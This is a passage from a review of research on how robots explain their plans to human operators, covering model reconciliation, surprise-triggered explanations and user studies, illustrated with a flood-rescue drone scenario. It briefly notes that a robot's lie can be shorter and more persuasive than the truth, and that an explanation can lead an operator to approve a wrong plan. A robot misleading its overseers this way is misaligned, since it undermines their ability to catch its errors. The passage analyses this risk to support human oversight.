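If a robot that avoids fire takes the later detour 90% of the time, and one that doesn't takes it 10% of the time, the human partner's expectation of a detour rises from 26% to 44%. The planner averages how expected each action is across the plan, then subtracts the plan's weighted cost.

Hanni and Zhang also tried the method on a taxi that knows traffic is heavy when its observers believe it is light. The schedule observers expected lost 2.4, the best possible schedule earned 5.2, and the schedule from their method earned 4.2. In their test with 60 people, the expected schedule also left observers with the wrong idea about the traffic, which shows that a robot that always does what people expect can confirm their mistakes.

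This kind of explanation works only over several actions, and only if the person is watching. The river operator sees the drone make one turn on one of three screens, and has to decide whether to recall it before it does anything else. She needs a message to make that decision, though ordering the actions well might help her understand the rest of the flight.

### Choosing which part of the plan to announce

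*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) presents a method for choosing the steps that best show the listener which plan the robot is following, instead of listing the steps in order. The first few steps are often the least useful to describe, because many different plans begin the same way.

Their method assumes that the robot has an estimate of the plans the person thinks possible, with a probability for each. The value of a message o about the robot's actual plan π is its information gain. Apart from a term that is the same for every message, they write this as

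log P(o | π) − log (average of P(o) over the plans the person thinks possible).

A message scores well if it fits the robot's plan and few of the other possible plans. Suppose the river operator thinks the B drone is equally likely to be tracking a person at the bend, looking at a stranded car, going around a power line or flying home. The drone flies downstream in the first three cases.

| Message | Plans it fits | Operator's chance for the true plan afterwards | Information gain in bits |
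|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaving Sector B" | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "Flying downstream" | 3 | 1/3 | about 0.4 |
| "Going to circle over the outer bank" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Leaving Sector B" only repeats what the moving icon has already shown her. The last message describes something the drone will do later, and settles the question at once. In six standard planning problems, Persiani and Hellström likewise found that the most informative steps tended to be those that directly achieve the goal. In their warehouse example, a robot that lists its plan in order begins with "I will navigate to the central corridor," while the informative version begins with "I will grab a red circle." After hearing roughly a fifth of the plan in this form, the ten people in their study picked the right goal 85% of the time.

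The algorithm finds the best message of a given length by trying every combination of that many steps. A ten-step plan has 45 possible pairs of steps, so the search is quick for short messages. It becomes slow for long plans and long messages, but long messages are of no use to an operator in a hurry.

This method covers intent but not consequences, and it doesn't help the operator decide whether the drone is right. The formula gives a score of minus infinity to any message about a step that isn't in the plan, so the robot can't raise its score by misdescribing what it intends to do. But a drone that has mistaken a buoy for a man would get the same score for the same message as one that has correctly identified a man.

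The methods could be combined, with an informative message giving the operator the drone's intent and model reconciliation supplying the one or two facts that justify it. The message would still need a statement of consequences from another source.

### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

Model reconciliation needs both the robot's model and the person's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* notes that a robot would in practice have to learn the person's model, but assumes it is known to concentrate on the explanations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes the original method as assuming a known user model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call this assumption unrealistic for the disabled users they work with, who can't be expected to describe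 everything they believe about the robot. The person's model is unlikely to be easier to obtain in rescue work, because a commander's understanding of the scene can change with every radio call.

The robot can give a single explanation that works for every model the person might hold, called a conformant explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues give an example with four facts that the person may or may not know, which makes sixteen possible models. The explanation that covers all sixteen has three corrections, one of which the person already knew. They warn that such redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust. The robot can instead ask what the person knows before it explains. For example, it might ask a commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed, and say nothing more if she does. This shortens the message, but a busy commander has to answer a question.

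Besch and colleagues use the user's question instead of building a full model of the user. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm waits for a question, such as why it can't pick up the greenish cup. A language model matches the words to the objects and actions the robot knows about, and looks for a mismatch with what the user assumes. The robot may have no record of such an object, may not have seen it in the room, or may have to do something else first. Because the question shows what the user believes, the robot has less to guess. Like the other methods that wait for a question, this one can't help an operator who overrides the robot without asking.

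The person must also be able to use the facts she receives. The basic theory assumes that she plans as well as the robot does, so once her map is correct, she will immediately see that the robot's route is best. She might manage that on the P1 to P17 map. In a problem with fuel, deadlines and three drones, she could accept every correction and still not see why the plan follows from them. She and the robot also need a shared vocabulary. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that many modern systems learn internal representations that don't translate directly into human terms. A drone that recognises people with a trained vision model may be able to give her only a confidence score.

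### Computing time

Each step in the search for a smallest explanation involves solving a full planning problem. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) proved that the yes-or-no version of the task is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists generally believe this class contains problems harder than any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Chakraborti and colleagues timed their compromise method on six problems, three about a Mars rover and three about a robot barman. It took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models had two disagreements, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they had ten. With ten disagreements, four of the six problems took longer than the eleven minutes of battery the B drone has left. Sreedharan and colleagues made the explanation part of an ordinary planning problem. Their version solved 39 of 75 test problems within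 the time limit, compared with 22 for an approximate form of the older search.

These test problems are harder than many real disagreements. Checking the commander's map takes at most seven small route searches, which a computer can finish almost instantly. A robot that only handles disagreements about a few passages or sectors could probably explain them in time. It would have more trouble if the person might also be wrong about its abilities, goals and rules, since the number of possible models doubles with each extra fact in question.

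### When the robot's own model is wrong

Suppose there is a fire between P2 and P3, as the commander believes, but a faulty heat sensor has led the robot to mark the passage as clear. The search still produces the same two corrections. If the commander accepts them, the explanation is complete by definition, because the robot's route now looks best to her. But she has replaced a correct belief with a false one and approved a route that takes the robot into the fire.

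Completeness therefore tests whether the human accepts the robot's decision. It also tests whether the decision is correct only when the robot's model is accurate, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. They also note that the robot is kept honest by the rule that corrections must agree with its model. Without this rule, *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* observes, a lie may be shorter than the truth and easier to accept.

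The method can still help someone catch a mistake, because it reduces a whole plan to the few facts the disagreement depends on. A commander who hears "P2 to P3 is clear" knows what to check, and a camera image sent with the message might show her the smoke.

Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed. In the simplest case, the robot changes its record to match. If the user tells it about an object it has missed, it first checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. A rescue robot would need to check every correction against its sensor data, since the commander's map is old. If it accepted without checking that P16 to P17 was clear, it would turn round and drive to a passage it had already found closed.

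## Rules for deciding when the robot should speak

Model reconciliation requires a detailed model of what the person believes, and a drone over a flooded river is unlikely to have one. Several research groups have proposed a simpler rule, in which the robot explains its next move if it estimates that the move will probably surprise the person.

### Three purposes and seven triggers

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, trace this idea to their work at the research institute SRI International. While building autonomous agents for mixed teams of people and machines, they sometimes saw an agent suddenly turn away from its destination. They almost always suspected a fault at first, but when they looked closer they found a good reason, such as a more urgent task. A screen showing the agents' current plans helped somewhat, but it suited the designers better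 than the people who would later work with the agents.

Explanations can be sorted into three kinds by purpose. Some inform the person by answering plain questions, such as where the robot is going. These are most useful while the person is still learning how the robot makes decisions. Others reconcile, by addressing a violated expectation, preferably before the person sees the effects. The third kind primes the person to help by saying why the robot needs help. For example, a robot with low confidence in its best option might ask its supervisor to confirm or override it. When a robot is searching a river, "Searching strip 4 of 9" informs, "Leaving Sector B to track a possible person" reconciles, and "Person or buoy? Please check image" primes.

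Gervasio and colleagues focus on explanations that reconcile what the partner expects with what the robot does, and they list seven situations that should trigger one. The table adds detection methods from a related patent application and messages invented for the river example.

| Trigger | What the person expects | How the robot could detect it | Possible message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from past behaviour | The robot will act as it did in similar situations | Compare the action with performance logs | "Flying higher than usual because of gusts" |
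| Unusual situation | Normal operation | Check whether the conditions behind the action are rare | "Pausing search: rescue helicopter crossing sector" |
| Information the human lacks | The robot knows what she knows | Find decisions that rest on data she hasn't seen | "Possible person in branches, image attached" |
| Violated preference | The robot will respect stated preferences | Work out what it would have done by following them | "Entering no-fly zone to escape high winds" |
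| Equivalent options | The robot will take the obvious option | Measure how similar the options' outcomes are | "North bank first; south bank first would take as long" |
| Plan deviation | The robot will carry on with its plan | Look for a marked change of direction or target | "Leaving Sector B for outer bank" |
| Indirect route | The robot's heading shows where it is going | Compare its apparent destination with the real one | "Going round power line, then back to Sector B" |

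The triggers overlap. The B drone's turn towards the bend is a change of plan, but it is also based on information the operator lacks. Most of the other triggers can also cause a plan deviation in the broad sense, which includes detours that surprise only the operator.

Gervasio and colleagues rely on what they call expectation norms, the common-sense expectations of anyone who shares the robot's goals, rather than modelling each person. For instance, if the person doesn't know the current plan, they assume she expects the robot to keep moving towards the same target. The weakness of any such general rule is that the same event can surprise one observer more than another, a point made in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper on road traffic. A firefighter who has searched rivers for years may expect the drone to try the outer bank, while a volunteer on her first shift probably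 won't.

### New targets and new priorities

Gervasio and colleagues think that naming the new target may be enough when a drone diverts to a group of people it has just detected. If the drone decides to rescue Group 5 before Group 4, and the operator already knew about both, the message must also give a reason, such as a fire near Group 5 that is growing faster than expected.

Once the operator hears about a new group, she can work out for herself why a rescue drone would go there. But she already knew about Groups 4 and 5 and expected the drone to go to Group 4 first, so she learns little more from "Rescuing Group 5 first" than from the map. She needs to know what changed the order.

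The shorter message works only if the human partner shares the drone's priorities. The drone needs little justification for leaving a fire to rescue people, but much more for leaving people to fight a new fire. The partner still needs a photograph to check that the target is real. Even the longer message tells her why Group 5 comes first but not whether Group 4 can wait.

Gervasio and colleagues tried proactive explanations on four people in mid-2017. The participants looked at snapshots of an imaginary fire and rescue operation and tried to understand what the drones were doing. In one condition, they saw the drones' assignments and the state of each fire and group, and could ask basic questions. In the other, text pop-ups also explained certain decisions before anyone asked. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one singled out those about anything counterintuitive or any big change. They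 also all wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities.

The researchers say only that the study partly validated their decision to work on proactive explanation, and even that may overstate the evidence. If only half of all operators would find such messages useful, all four people in a sample of four would still say so one time in sixteen. The participants also worked from snapshots and had no drone whose decisions they could accept or override, so the study cannot show whether the pop-ups would have helped anyone catch a drone's mistake.

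### Building a surprise detector

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, calls the SRI proposal a conceptual framework. The patent application, *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020), gives more engineering detail. It describes a robot that keeps a running record of its decisions. The record covers the tasks the robot has taken on, changed or dropped, the strategies it considered for each one, and its reasons for choosing among them. If several robots share a job, the record also covers which ones the system considered for each role and how well each one suited that role.

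A set of classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) then uses each action, its context and its rationale to estimate how surprising the action will be. The estimate may be a yes or no, a degree, a probability, or a category such as "surprising to novices". If the probability passes a threshold, the system writes an explanation and displays the action, the reason and the context in separate windows. The application suggests adding controls that let the user approve or overrule the decision.

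Designers can write the classifiers by hand or train them on data. A hand-written classifier for violated preferences would work out what the robot would have done if it had followed the user's preferences, and flag any difference from what it did. Another method, suited to robots that have learned their behaviour by trial and error, makes small changes to the robot's path and looks for points where they lead to very different outcomes. This measures how much a decision matters rather than how surprising it is, but a person would often want to hear about such decisions anyway.

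The application's stated aim is to improve trust, but it reports no trial with users. None of the classifiers tests whether the robot is right, so a drone chasing a buoy by mistake would promptly send the operator a well-organised but false explanation.

### Predicting the operator's route

In 2015, Reitter and colleagues, from Penn State, Drexel University and Lockheed Martin, proposed predicting what a robot operator expects when planning a route. Their model runs in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought. The robot explains itself when its path differs from the one the model predicts.

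In the model, an operator picks a straight stretch that brings the robot closer to its goal, picks another from the end of that one, and backtracks if she gets stuck, so her route may not be the shortest. Suppose a robot's goal is 20 metres away, and it can take either of two corridors. The first runs 12 metres straight towards the goal and stops at a wall, from which the way round is another 30 metres. The second runs 14 metres at an angle, and from its end the robot can drive the last 15 metres directly. The second route is shorter, at 29 metres against 42, but an operator who takes whichever stretch gets closest will choose the first corridor, because it ends only 8 metres from the goal. A robot that correctly takes the second corridor should therefore explain why.

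The researchers had built the model earlier, to match the waypoints (points on a route) that operators set for simulated search-and-rescue robots, and had tested it on mazes and on data from people controlling 4, 8 or 12 robots. The new experiment was to compare four conditions:

- no explanations
- explanations only when the operator asks
- constant, detailed explanations
- explanations only when the model predicts surprise

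Participants would divide their attention between the robot and a second visual task. Reitter and colleagues expected trust to be higher in all three conditions with explanations, but performance on both tasks to be best in the last. They planned to measure trust with a questionnaire and to record neglect tolerance.

They noted that more trust is not always desirable, and planned a second experiment with one good and one poor robot in each condition. The poor robot would steer around broken glass, which it could safely cross, and drive into water, which it should avoid, leaving the operator to correct the errors by hand. This would have tested whether explanations help people tell a good robot from a poor one. The two-page poster announces an analysis of 40 participants but gives no results, and there seems to be no later report of the experiment. Other researchers have since compared proactive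 explanations with explanations on request.

A route model may add little for the B drone, because simply assuming that the drone will keep going the same way would be enough to detect its change of destination. The model would be more useful for preventing unnecessary messages. If a robot turns sharply to go round a desk, a rule based on direction alone would trigger a message, whereas the model might predict that the operator would have turned there too.

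### A home robot that learns what people expect

The SRI and ACT-R proposals both assume that surprised people want explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) examined this assumption in an online survey of 33 students, researchers and academics. Participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read about a household task in which it did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

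If the fitted equation uses the ratings as participants gave them, the predicted chance of wanting an explanation is about 42% for someone who was not at all surprised, 71% for someone one point higher on the scale, and 89% for someone at the middle. A robot that speaks only when it predicts surprise would therefore leave some people without an explanation they wanted. These percentages may be too high for real work, though, because saying yes in a survey takes no time away from anything else.

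The participants also rated six types of explanation for usefulness. Those that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4 out of 5, and adding a redundant action lowered this to 4.1. Long accounts of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.9, and long accounts of its intentions averaged 3.3. Explanations that named only the action or only the overall goal scored lowest, at 1.5 and 1.6. In the kitchen, the user had set the goal, so hearing it again helped little. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) likewise found that people facing unexpected behaviour preferred explanations detailed enough to show how the robot had reached its decision.

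Wang and colleagues derived two algorithms from these results for robots whose software represents beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. The first determines when the robot should explain an action. For each action *a*, the robot stores a set *N*(*a*) of actions that the person expects to follow it. If the next action in the robot's plan is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every step the first time, but designers can fill in the obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for each user, so it might explain a trip to the kitchen to someone who didn't hear the order to clean it.

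The second algorithm decides what to say. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher before picking up any cups. The algorithm collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plan containing it: the cup is used, the dishwasher is closed, and the robot's hand is empty. It then finds the next action that changes one of these conditions, which is opening the dishwasher. Put into words, the result might be "The dishwasher is closed and my hand is empty, so I'm going there to open it."

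Wang and colleagues built a working software prototype but did not test the algorithms on users. Explaining the dishwasher only once makes sense in a kitchen, but the same rule would be dangerous on the river. After the B drone's first false alarm, "track object" would count as an expected action after "search strip", and the drone would leave its sector for the next buoy without explaining why. The operator might well expect the move by then, but she would still have no evidence about what the drone had found. A rescue version would need to explain every departure that leaves an area unsearched, however familiar. It would also need to state the consequences, since the second algorithm reports only why the robot acts and what it will do next.

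### False alarms and missed surprises

*Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2012) describes a Seattle traffic service that gives some idea of how well software can predict surprise. The service had more than 2,500 users when the work was first presented in 2005. It compared the traffic at each bottleneck with what was usual for the time, day and weather, and marked anything with a probability of 0.10 or less as surprising, whether or not any driver was surprised. A model trained to predict these surprises half an hour ahead could catch about half of them at many bottlenecks, while raising a false alarm in about 5% of the other cases.

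A robot has an advantage over the traffic service because it knows what it is about to do, but it still has to guess what the person expects. Suppose the drones make 200 decisions in a day, ten of which would surprise the operator, and their detector performs as well as the traffic model. It would flag five of the ten surprises and nine or ten of the other 190 decisions, so about two-thirds of its messages would be unnecessary.

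Those messages may still be worth sending. In the earlier river calculation, a useful message raised the score by 4.5 points on average, and each second of reading lowered it by 0.1. The table applies those figures to the ten surprising decisions and assumes that messages about the other decisions gain nothing. The looser detector is a hypothetical one that catches 90% of surprises and has a 20% false alarm rate.

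| Rule | Surprises explained, of 10 | Unnecessary messages | Net points if reading takes 10 seconds | Net points if reading takes 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never explain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain everything | 10 | 190 | −155 | −15 |
| Strict detector | 5 | 9.5 | 8 | 18.2 |
| Looser detector | 9 | 38 | −6.5 | 26.4 |

When messages take ten seconds to read, the strict detector does best, even though it misses half the surprises. If the same evidence can be read in three seconds, the looser detector does better. A designer therefore needs to know the reading time before setting the threshold. The drone should also explain itself when the stakes are high, such as when an override might leave a man in the water, even if surprise is fairly unlikely.

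The harm an interruption does is hard to measure. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students memorise ten words and remember them while crossing a room, where a robot sometimes asked where they were going. The students recalled about 75% of the words whether or not the robot interrupted, but rated it as less helpful when it did. "What station are you going to?" was significantly more distracting than no question, while yes-or-no questions were not. The robot only asked questions, and each exchange lasted about five seconds. An explanation could easily do more harm to an operator watching three video feeds, since the missing man might drift past while she reads it.

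*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, suggests that a robot delay its explanation if the user is busy with something important. It also proposes treating an explanation as one of the robot's possible actions, so that a standard learning algorithm can learn when to give one. The B drone can't wait long, because the operator may recall it within seconds. The algorithm would also need a measure of success that counts correct overrides as well as acceptances.

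Krause and Vossen (2020) argue in *When to explain* that a robot that waits for direct questions will miss many occasions when a person needs an explanation. They suggest watching for signs of confusion, such as lowered eyebrows or an "um", which tends to mark more uncertainty than an "uh". A camera on the operator's console might pick up these signs, but she won't show them until she has noticed the turn, and she will miss it if she is looking at the A drone's feed.

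Surprise is also a poor guide to mistakes that look normal. Suppose the C drone's lens mists over while it flies up and down its sector, reporting no sightings. The drone is doing what the operator expects, so a surprise detector isn't triggered and she marks the sector as searched. Krause and Vossen include the robot's own uncertainty among their triggers, and say that it should then explain why its decision might not be trustworthy. A drone that detected the poor image could warn her that the sector needs searching again. If its software doesn't detect the mist, none of these rules will produce a message.

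## Experiments on the timing and amount of explanation

The rules for deciding when a robot should speak all assume that a well-timed explanation helps the person who receives it. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, tested this assumption in a simulated rescue, using a comparison similar to the one Reitter and colleagues had planned. Much like the river operator, the participants followed a robot from a distance as it kept leaving its agreed route.

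### A search through a collapsed building

Sixty people from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, with an average age of 22, each served as navigator for a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Before the robot set off, the two went over the planned route, including the order of the rooms. The navigator then followed the robot's camera feed and marked victims and structural changes on a paper floor plan from before the collapse. A wooden frame over the monitor narrowed the view, and the pair could communicate by text chat.

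A trained researcher behind a wall steered the robot and replied with scripted phrases, while participants thought the robot was autonomous. Researchers use this method, called Wizard of Oz, to test abilities that would be too expensive to build.

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In each, debris blocked the planned route in four places, and the robot had to give up on a room or take a detour. In four other places, the robot found a new opening in a wall and used it to reach the next room. The second mission added a wall that collapsed as the robot passed, and victims who would die unless the team reached them within ten minutes.

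| Group (15 people each) | How the robot dealt with deviations |
|---|---|
| Always explain | Explained them unprompted and answered further questions |
| Explain if asked | Explained them only when the navigator asked |
| Asked with priming | The same, but the navigator had practised starting the conversation during training |
| Never explain | Answered requests with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that" |

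In every group, the robot also sent routine updates, such as which room it would search next.

Chiou and colleagues added the primed group because most people in their pilot tests never asked the robot for information. Surveys like the one by Wang and colleagues, in which surprised people usually said they wanted an explanation, may therefore be a poor guide to whether people will ask for one while they are busy with a map and a video feed.

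The researchers expected unprompted explanations to work best. A navigator who asks for an explanation has to work out what she needs to know, form a question, send it, watch for the answer and take it in. If the explanation comes unprompted, she only has to watch for it and take it in. They also saw a risk that constant messages would overload navigators or make them passive.

### What the four groups achieved

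The main score was the percentage of victims whose location and condition the navigator recorded correctly. The researchers also calculated the percentage of collapses and openings that the navigator had marked on the map. They used this to measure shared situation awareness, meaning how far the robot and the navigator had the same picture of the building.

| Measure | Overall difference between the four groups |
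|---|---|
| Victims identified | Not significant (p = 0.728) |
| Map accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.136) |
| Workload reported by navigators | Not significant (p = 0.424) |
| Trust in the robot | Not significant (p above 0.05) |

A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the robot's way of explaining had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

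When Chiou and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, the always-explain group had more accurate maps than the primed group (p = 0.020). But four groups make six pairs, and each comparison adds a chance of a misleading result. Their method guards against this only if the overall test is significant, which it wasn't. A simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. The always-explain group also did not do significantly better than the group whose robot never explained anything.

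The map score should have favoured the always-explain group. When the robot reports an opening in a wall, it tells the navigator what to draw, so a higher score could come from copying the robot's messages rather than from understanding the situation better.

The clearest benefit of unprompted explanations was that people asked fewer questions. Navigators in the always-explain group requested less information than those in any other group (p < 0.001), although they didn't report a lower workload. An operator with three drones would probably welcome fewer exchanges, but the number of victims found did not detectably increase here.

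These results don't prove that explanations are useless, because an experiment with only 15 people in each group could easily have missed a modest benefit. The always-explain group also had the least experience of Minecraft, rating itself 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.7 for the explain-if-asked group. This difference may have hidden some of the benefit of the explanations.

### Why the abstract sounds stronger

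Chiou and colleagues write in their abstract that performance and shared situation awareness were best supported by "a moderate level of explanations and the robot pushing information". This claim comes from a regression that tested for a relationship between a team's scores and the number of messages of each kind it exchanged, not from a comparison of groups with different numbers of explanations.

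For map accuracy, the part of the regression that deals with explanations is

8.65*n* − 3.80*n*²,

where *n* is the number of explanations in a mission. Assuming that the researchers entered the counts without adjusting them, one explanation goes with a map score 4.9 percentage points higher than none. Two go with a score 2.1 points higher, and three with a score 8.3 points lower. The best number is therefore about one, in a mission with at least eight deviations.

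The regression still cannot show how many explanations a robot should volunteer, so it doesn't support explaining one deviation in eight. The researchers counted a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question. They counted unprompted explanations as "pushed information", along with routine updates about rooms. By this count, the robot that explained every deviation gave fewer explanations than the one that waited for questions.

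The results for pushed information, the messages a robot sends without being asked, are also mixed. Map accuracy was highest when the robot sent a moderate number of these messages, although the evidence that accuracy fell beyond that point was borderline (p = 0.051). The coefficients for victims identified show the opposite pattern, with the score falling and then rising as the robot sends more messages. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a moderate amount of pushed information went with better performance.

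The results call for caution for other reasons too. A navigator who asks one good question may be more attentive than one who asks none or five, and would have drawn a better map anyway. Software selected the variables by trying different combinations, which tends to make the selected ones look more reliable than they are. The analysis also treated each person's two missions as separate observations. Even so, the regressions accounted for only 14.6% of the variation in map accuracy and 20.7% of the variation in victims identified.

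Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots volunteer explanations and answer further questions. This is sensible advice because few pilot participants asked for anything, but their experiment doesn't show that following it saves more victims. The journal published a correction to *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* in September 2022, which is relevant to anyone reusing the figures.

### A robot that never needed stopping

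Every blockage the robot reported in this experiment was real, and every new opening led where the robot said it did, so navigators would always have been right to accept what it told them. Chiou and colleagues did not measure overrides, and navigators had no good reason to override the robot. An experiment on whether explanations help people catch errors would need a robot that sometimes reports a blockage where the doorway is clear. A navigator who accepted such a report would leave a room unsearched and might miss a victim.

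The camera feed also showed many of the reasons for the robot's changes of plan. A navigator who saw the robot reach a pile of rubble and turn around did not need a message about the rubble. Chiou and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the explanations had so little effect on trust. They also think explanations may matter more when the robot and the person have conflicting goals.

The researcher who played the robot from behind the wall was not entirely consistent. After training, the robot should have behaved identically in the explain-if-asked and primed groups, but teams in the primed group exchanged more unrequested information (p = 0.012), and the extra messages came mainly from the robot. Differences between the groups may therefore partly reflect how the researcher played the robot.

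### Trust during the mission

Chiou and colleagues asked about trust only after each mission, when a brief loss of trust might already have passed. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked about it repeatedly during a game. Their study shows how trust can change after an unwelcome decision, but it is not a replication, because the robot refuses a request instead of leaving a route.

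The 38 participants played firefighters searching a building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through the game, the robot didn't come when called because, without the players' knowledge, it was helping a bystander out of the building. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told the rest that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot became available again after 30 seconds.

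| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| End of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, but recovered almost completely among players who had heard the reason. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.026). A longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed less difference between the groups. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, although the two were almost the same size.

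If the same pattern holds for the river operator, a good reason may have little effect on her trust in the first few seconds, when she has to decide whether to recall the drone. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal before they weigh the reason. Their ratings cannot show whether a distrustful player would have overridden the robot, because the game did not allow it and players had to keep working with the robot to put out the larger fires.

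### Warning of a failure before it happens

A robot can also explain a problem before or after the problem stops it. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an online study. A "proactive" robot predicted a failure and explained it in advance, while a "reactive" robot explained it afterwards. In both cases the robot spoke without being asked, so "reactive" here does not mean that someone requested the explanation.

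The 186 participants watched videos of a Fetch robot taking a screw from a bin and putting it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. An experimenter made the robot fail by emptying the bin, moving it, or placing the caddy out of reach. Every participant saw all three failures, each with a different type of message.

In the simplest version, the robot only announced that it could not complete its task. The late explanation named the failed action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." For the early explanation, the researchers added checks on the assumptions behind each action, such as whether the caddy was within reach. When a check failed, the robot named the problem and the step it would be unable to carry out.

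After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly.

| Actual cause | No reason given | Late explanation | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The late explanation was sometimes misleading. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard it thought there were screws that the robot couldn't detect, compared with 5% when the robot gave no reason. The robot had truthfully reported that it couldn't detect a screw, and people reasonably concluded that something was wrong with its vision. A worker who believed this might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

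People were also overconfident. When given no reason, they identified the right cause only about 39% of the time on average, but rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7. An operator who is given no reason might confidently misjudge the problem, override the robot, and then choose the wrong remedy.

Participants also trusted the robot most when it explained early, rating their trust at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 when it explained late and 3.7 when it gave no reason. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the early explanation. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend early explanations partly because greater trust should encourage people to adopt robots, but wider adoption is only a benefit if the robots deserve that trust.

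It isn't clear how much of the advantage came from timing, because the early explanation also included more detail about the cause. Participants rated the appropriateness of the timing 4.4 out of 7 for the late explanation and 3.8 for the message without a reason, even though the robot spoke at the same point in both. The content of the message evidently affected how people judged its timing. To separate the effects of timing and content, researchers would need to test an early warning that gives no cause and a late explanation that gives the full cause.

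Asking participants to diagnose the failure is a useful substitute for measuring overrides, since the right response depends on what has gone wrong. But these participants watched recordings and could not intervene. The robot's reports of problems were also always correct, so participants never had to decide whether to believe a false alarm.

### Explaining the robot's rules in advance

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested an explanation given before the robot moved. Their 60 participants played Snake, a simple video game, on a laptop while a small Cozmo robot crossed a grid map about a metre wide on the table beside them. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered a particular kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them received the explanation, which was that the robot's programming was meant to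 keep it off those squares.

Each person watched three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. In one run the robot made no errors, and in the other two it entered a forbidden square early or late. Rosenthal and Carter used performance at Snake as a stand-in for neglect tolerance. They assumed that a player who pressed more keys and lost fewer games was paying less attention to the robot.

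The explanation had no overall effect on play. On the first two maps, people who had heard it tended to press more keys and lose less often, but by the third map the difference had disappeared. This change across the maps was statistically significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and losses (p = 0.014), but the difference was not significant on any single map. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is new to people. That fits the data, but everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also explain the change.

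Unlike the rescue robot in Minecraft, this robot made errors. People who had heard the explanation reported them as quickly as everyone else, so there was no sign that they were dangerously neglecting the robot. But the errors were very easy to spot, and almost everyone reported them quickly and accurately. A harder monitoring task might have shown that the explanation made people less attentive. The button also only recorded the error and did not override the robot, which carried on.

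The explanation did not raise participants' trust ratings, but it may have helped them recognise a fault. People who knew which squares the robot should avoid were more inclined to say that it was malfunctioning after a run with an error than after a run without one. The ratings that people who had not heard the explanation gave after an error fell between these two and did not differ significantly from either. Learning a robot's rules in advance could therefore give a person grounds to override it. If the river operator knows that her drones leave a sector only for a possible person, a low battery or a hazard, she has reason to suspect a drone that leaves without reporting any of these.

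### Explanations people like better

For a master's thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent’s Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) ran an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 46 students and recent graduates led a robot through a simulated disaster site with 21 survivors. All the participants received explanations, but in different styles. When the robot was sure what to do, it acted and explained itself. Otherwise it gave the leader advice or asked for it.

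Before the main experiment, Kap had 21 other people rank five styles of explanation. They generally preferred the one that named the most important factor in the decision, such as a large obstacle blocking an entrance. For half the participants in that experiment, the robot alternated between this style and another high-ranking one. The other style was a contrastive explanation when the robot acted alone and a statement of its confidence when it gave or sought advice. For the remaining participants, the robot picked styles at random. Kap calls the first version adaptive, but the robot adapted to the role of team leader in general and did not learn each leader's preferences.

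| Measure | Adapted styles | Random styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.016 |
| Ease of understanding the robot, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.006 |
| Satisfaction with explanations, from 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.046 |
| Survivors saved | 36.2% | 34.4% | 0.434 |
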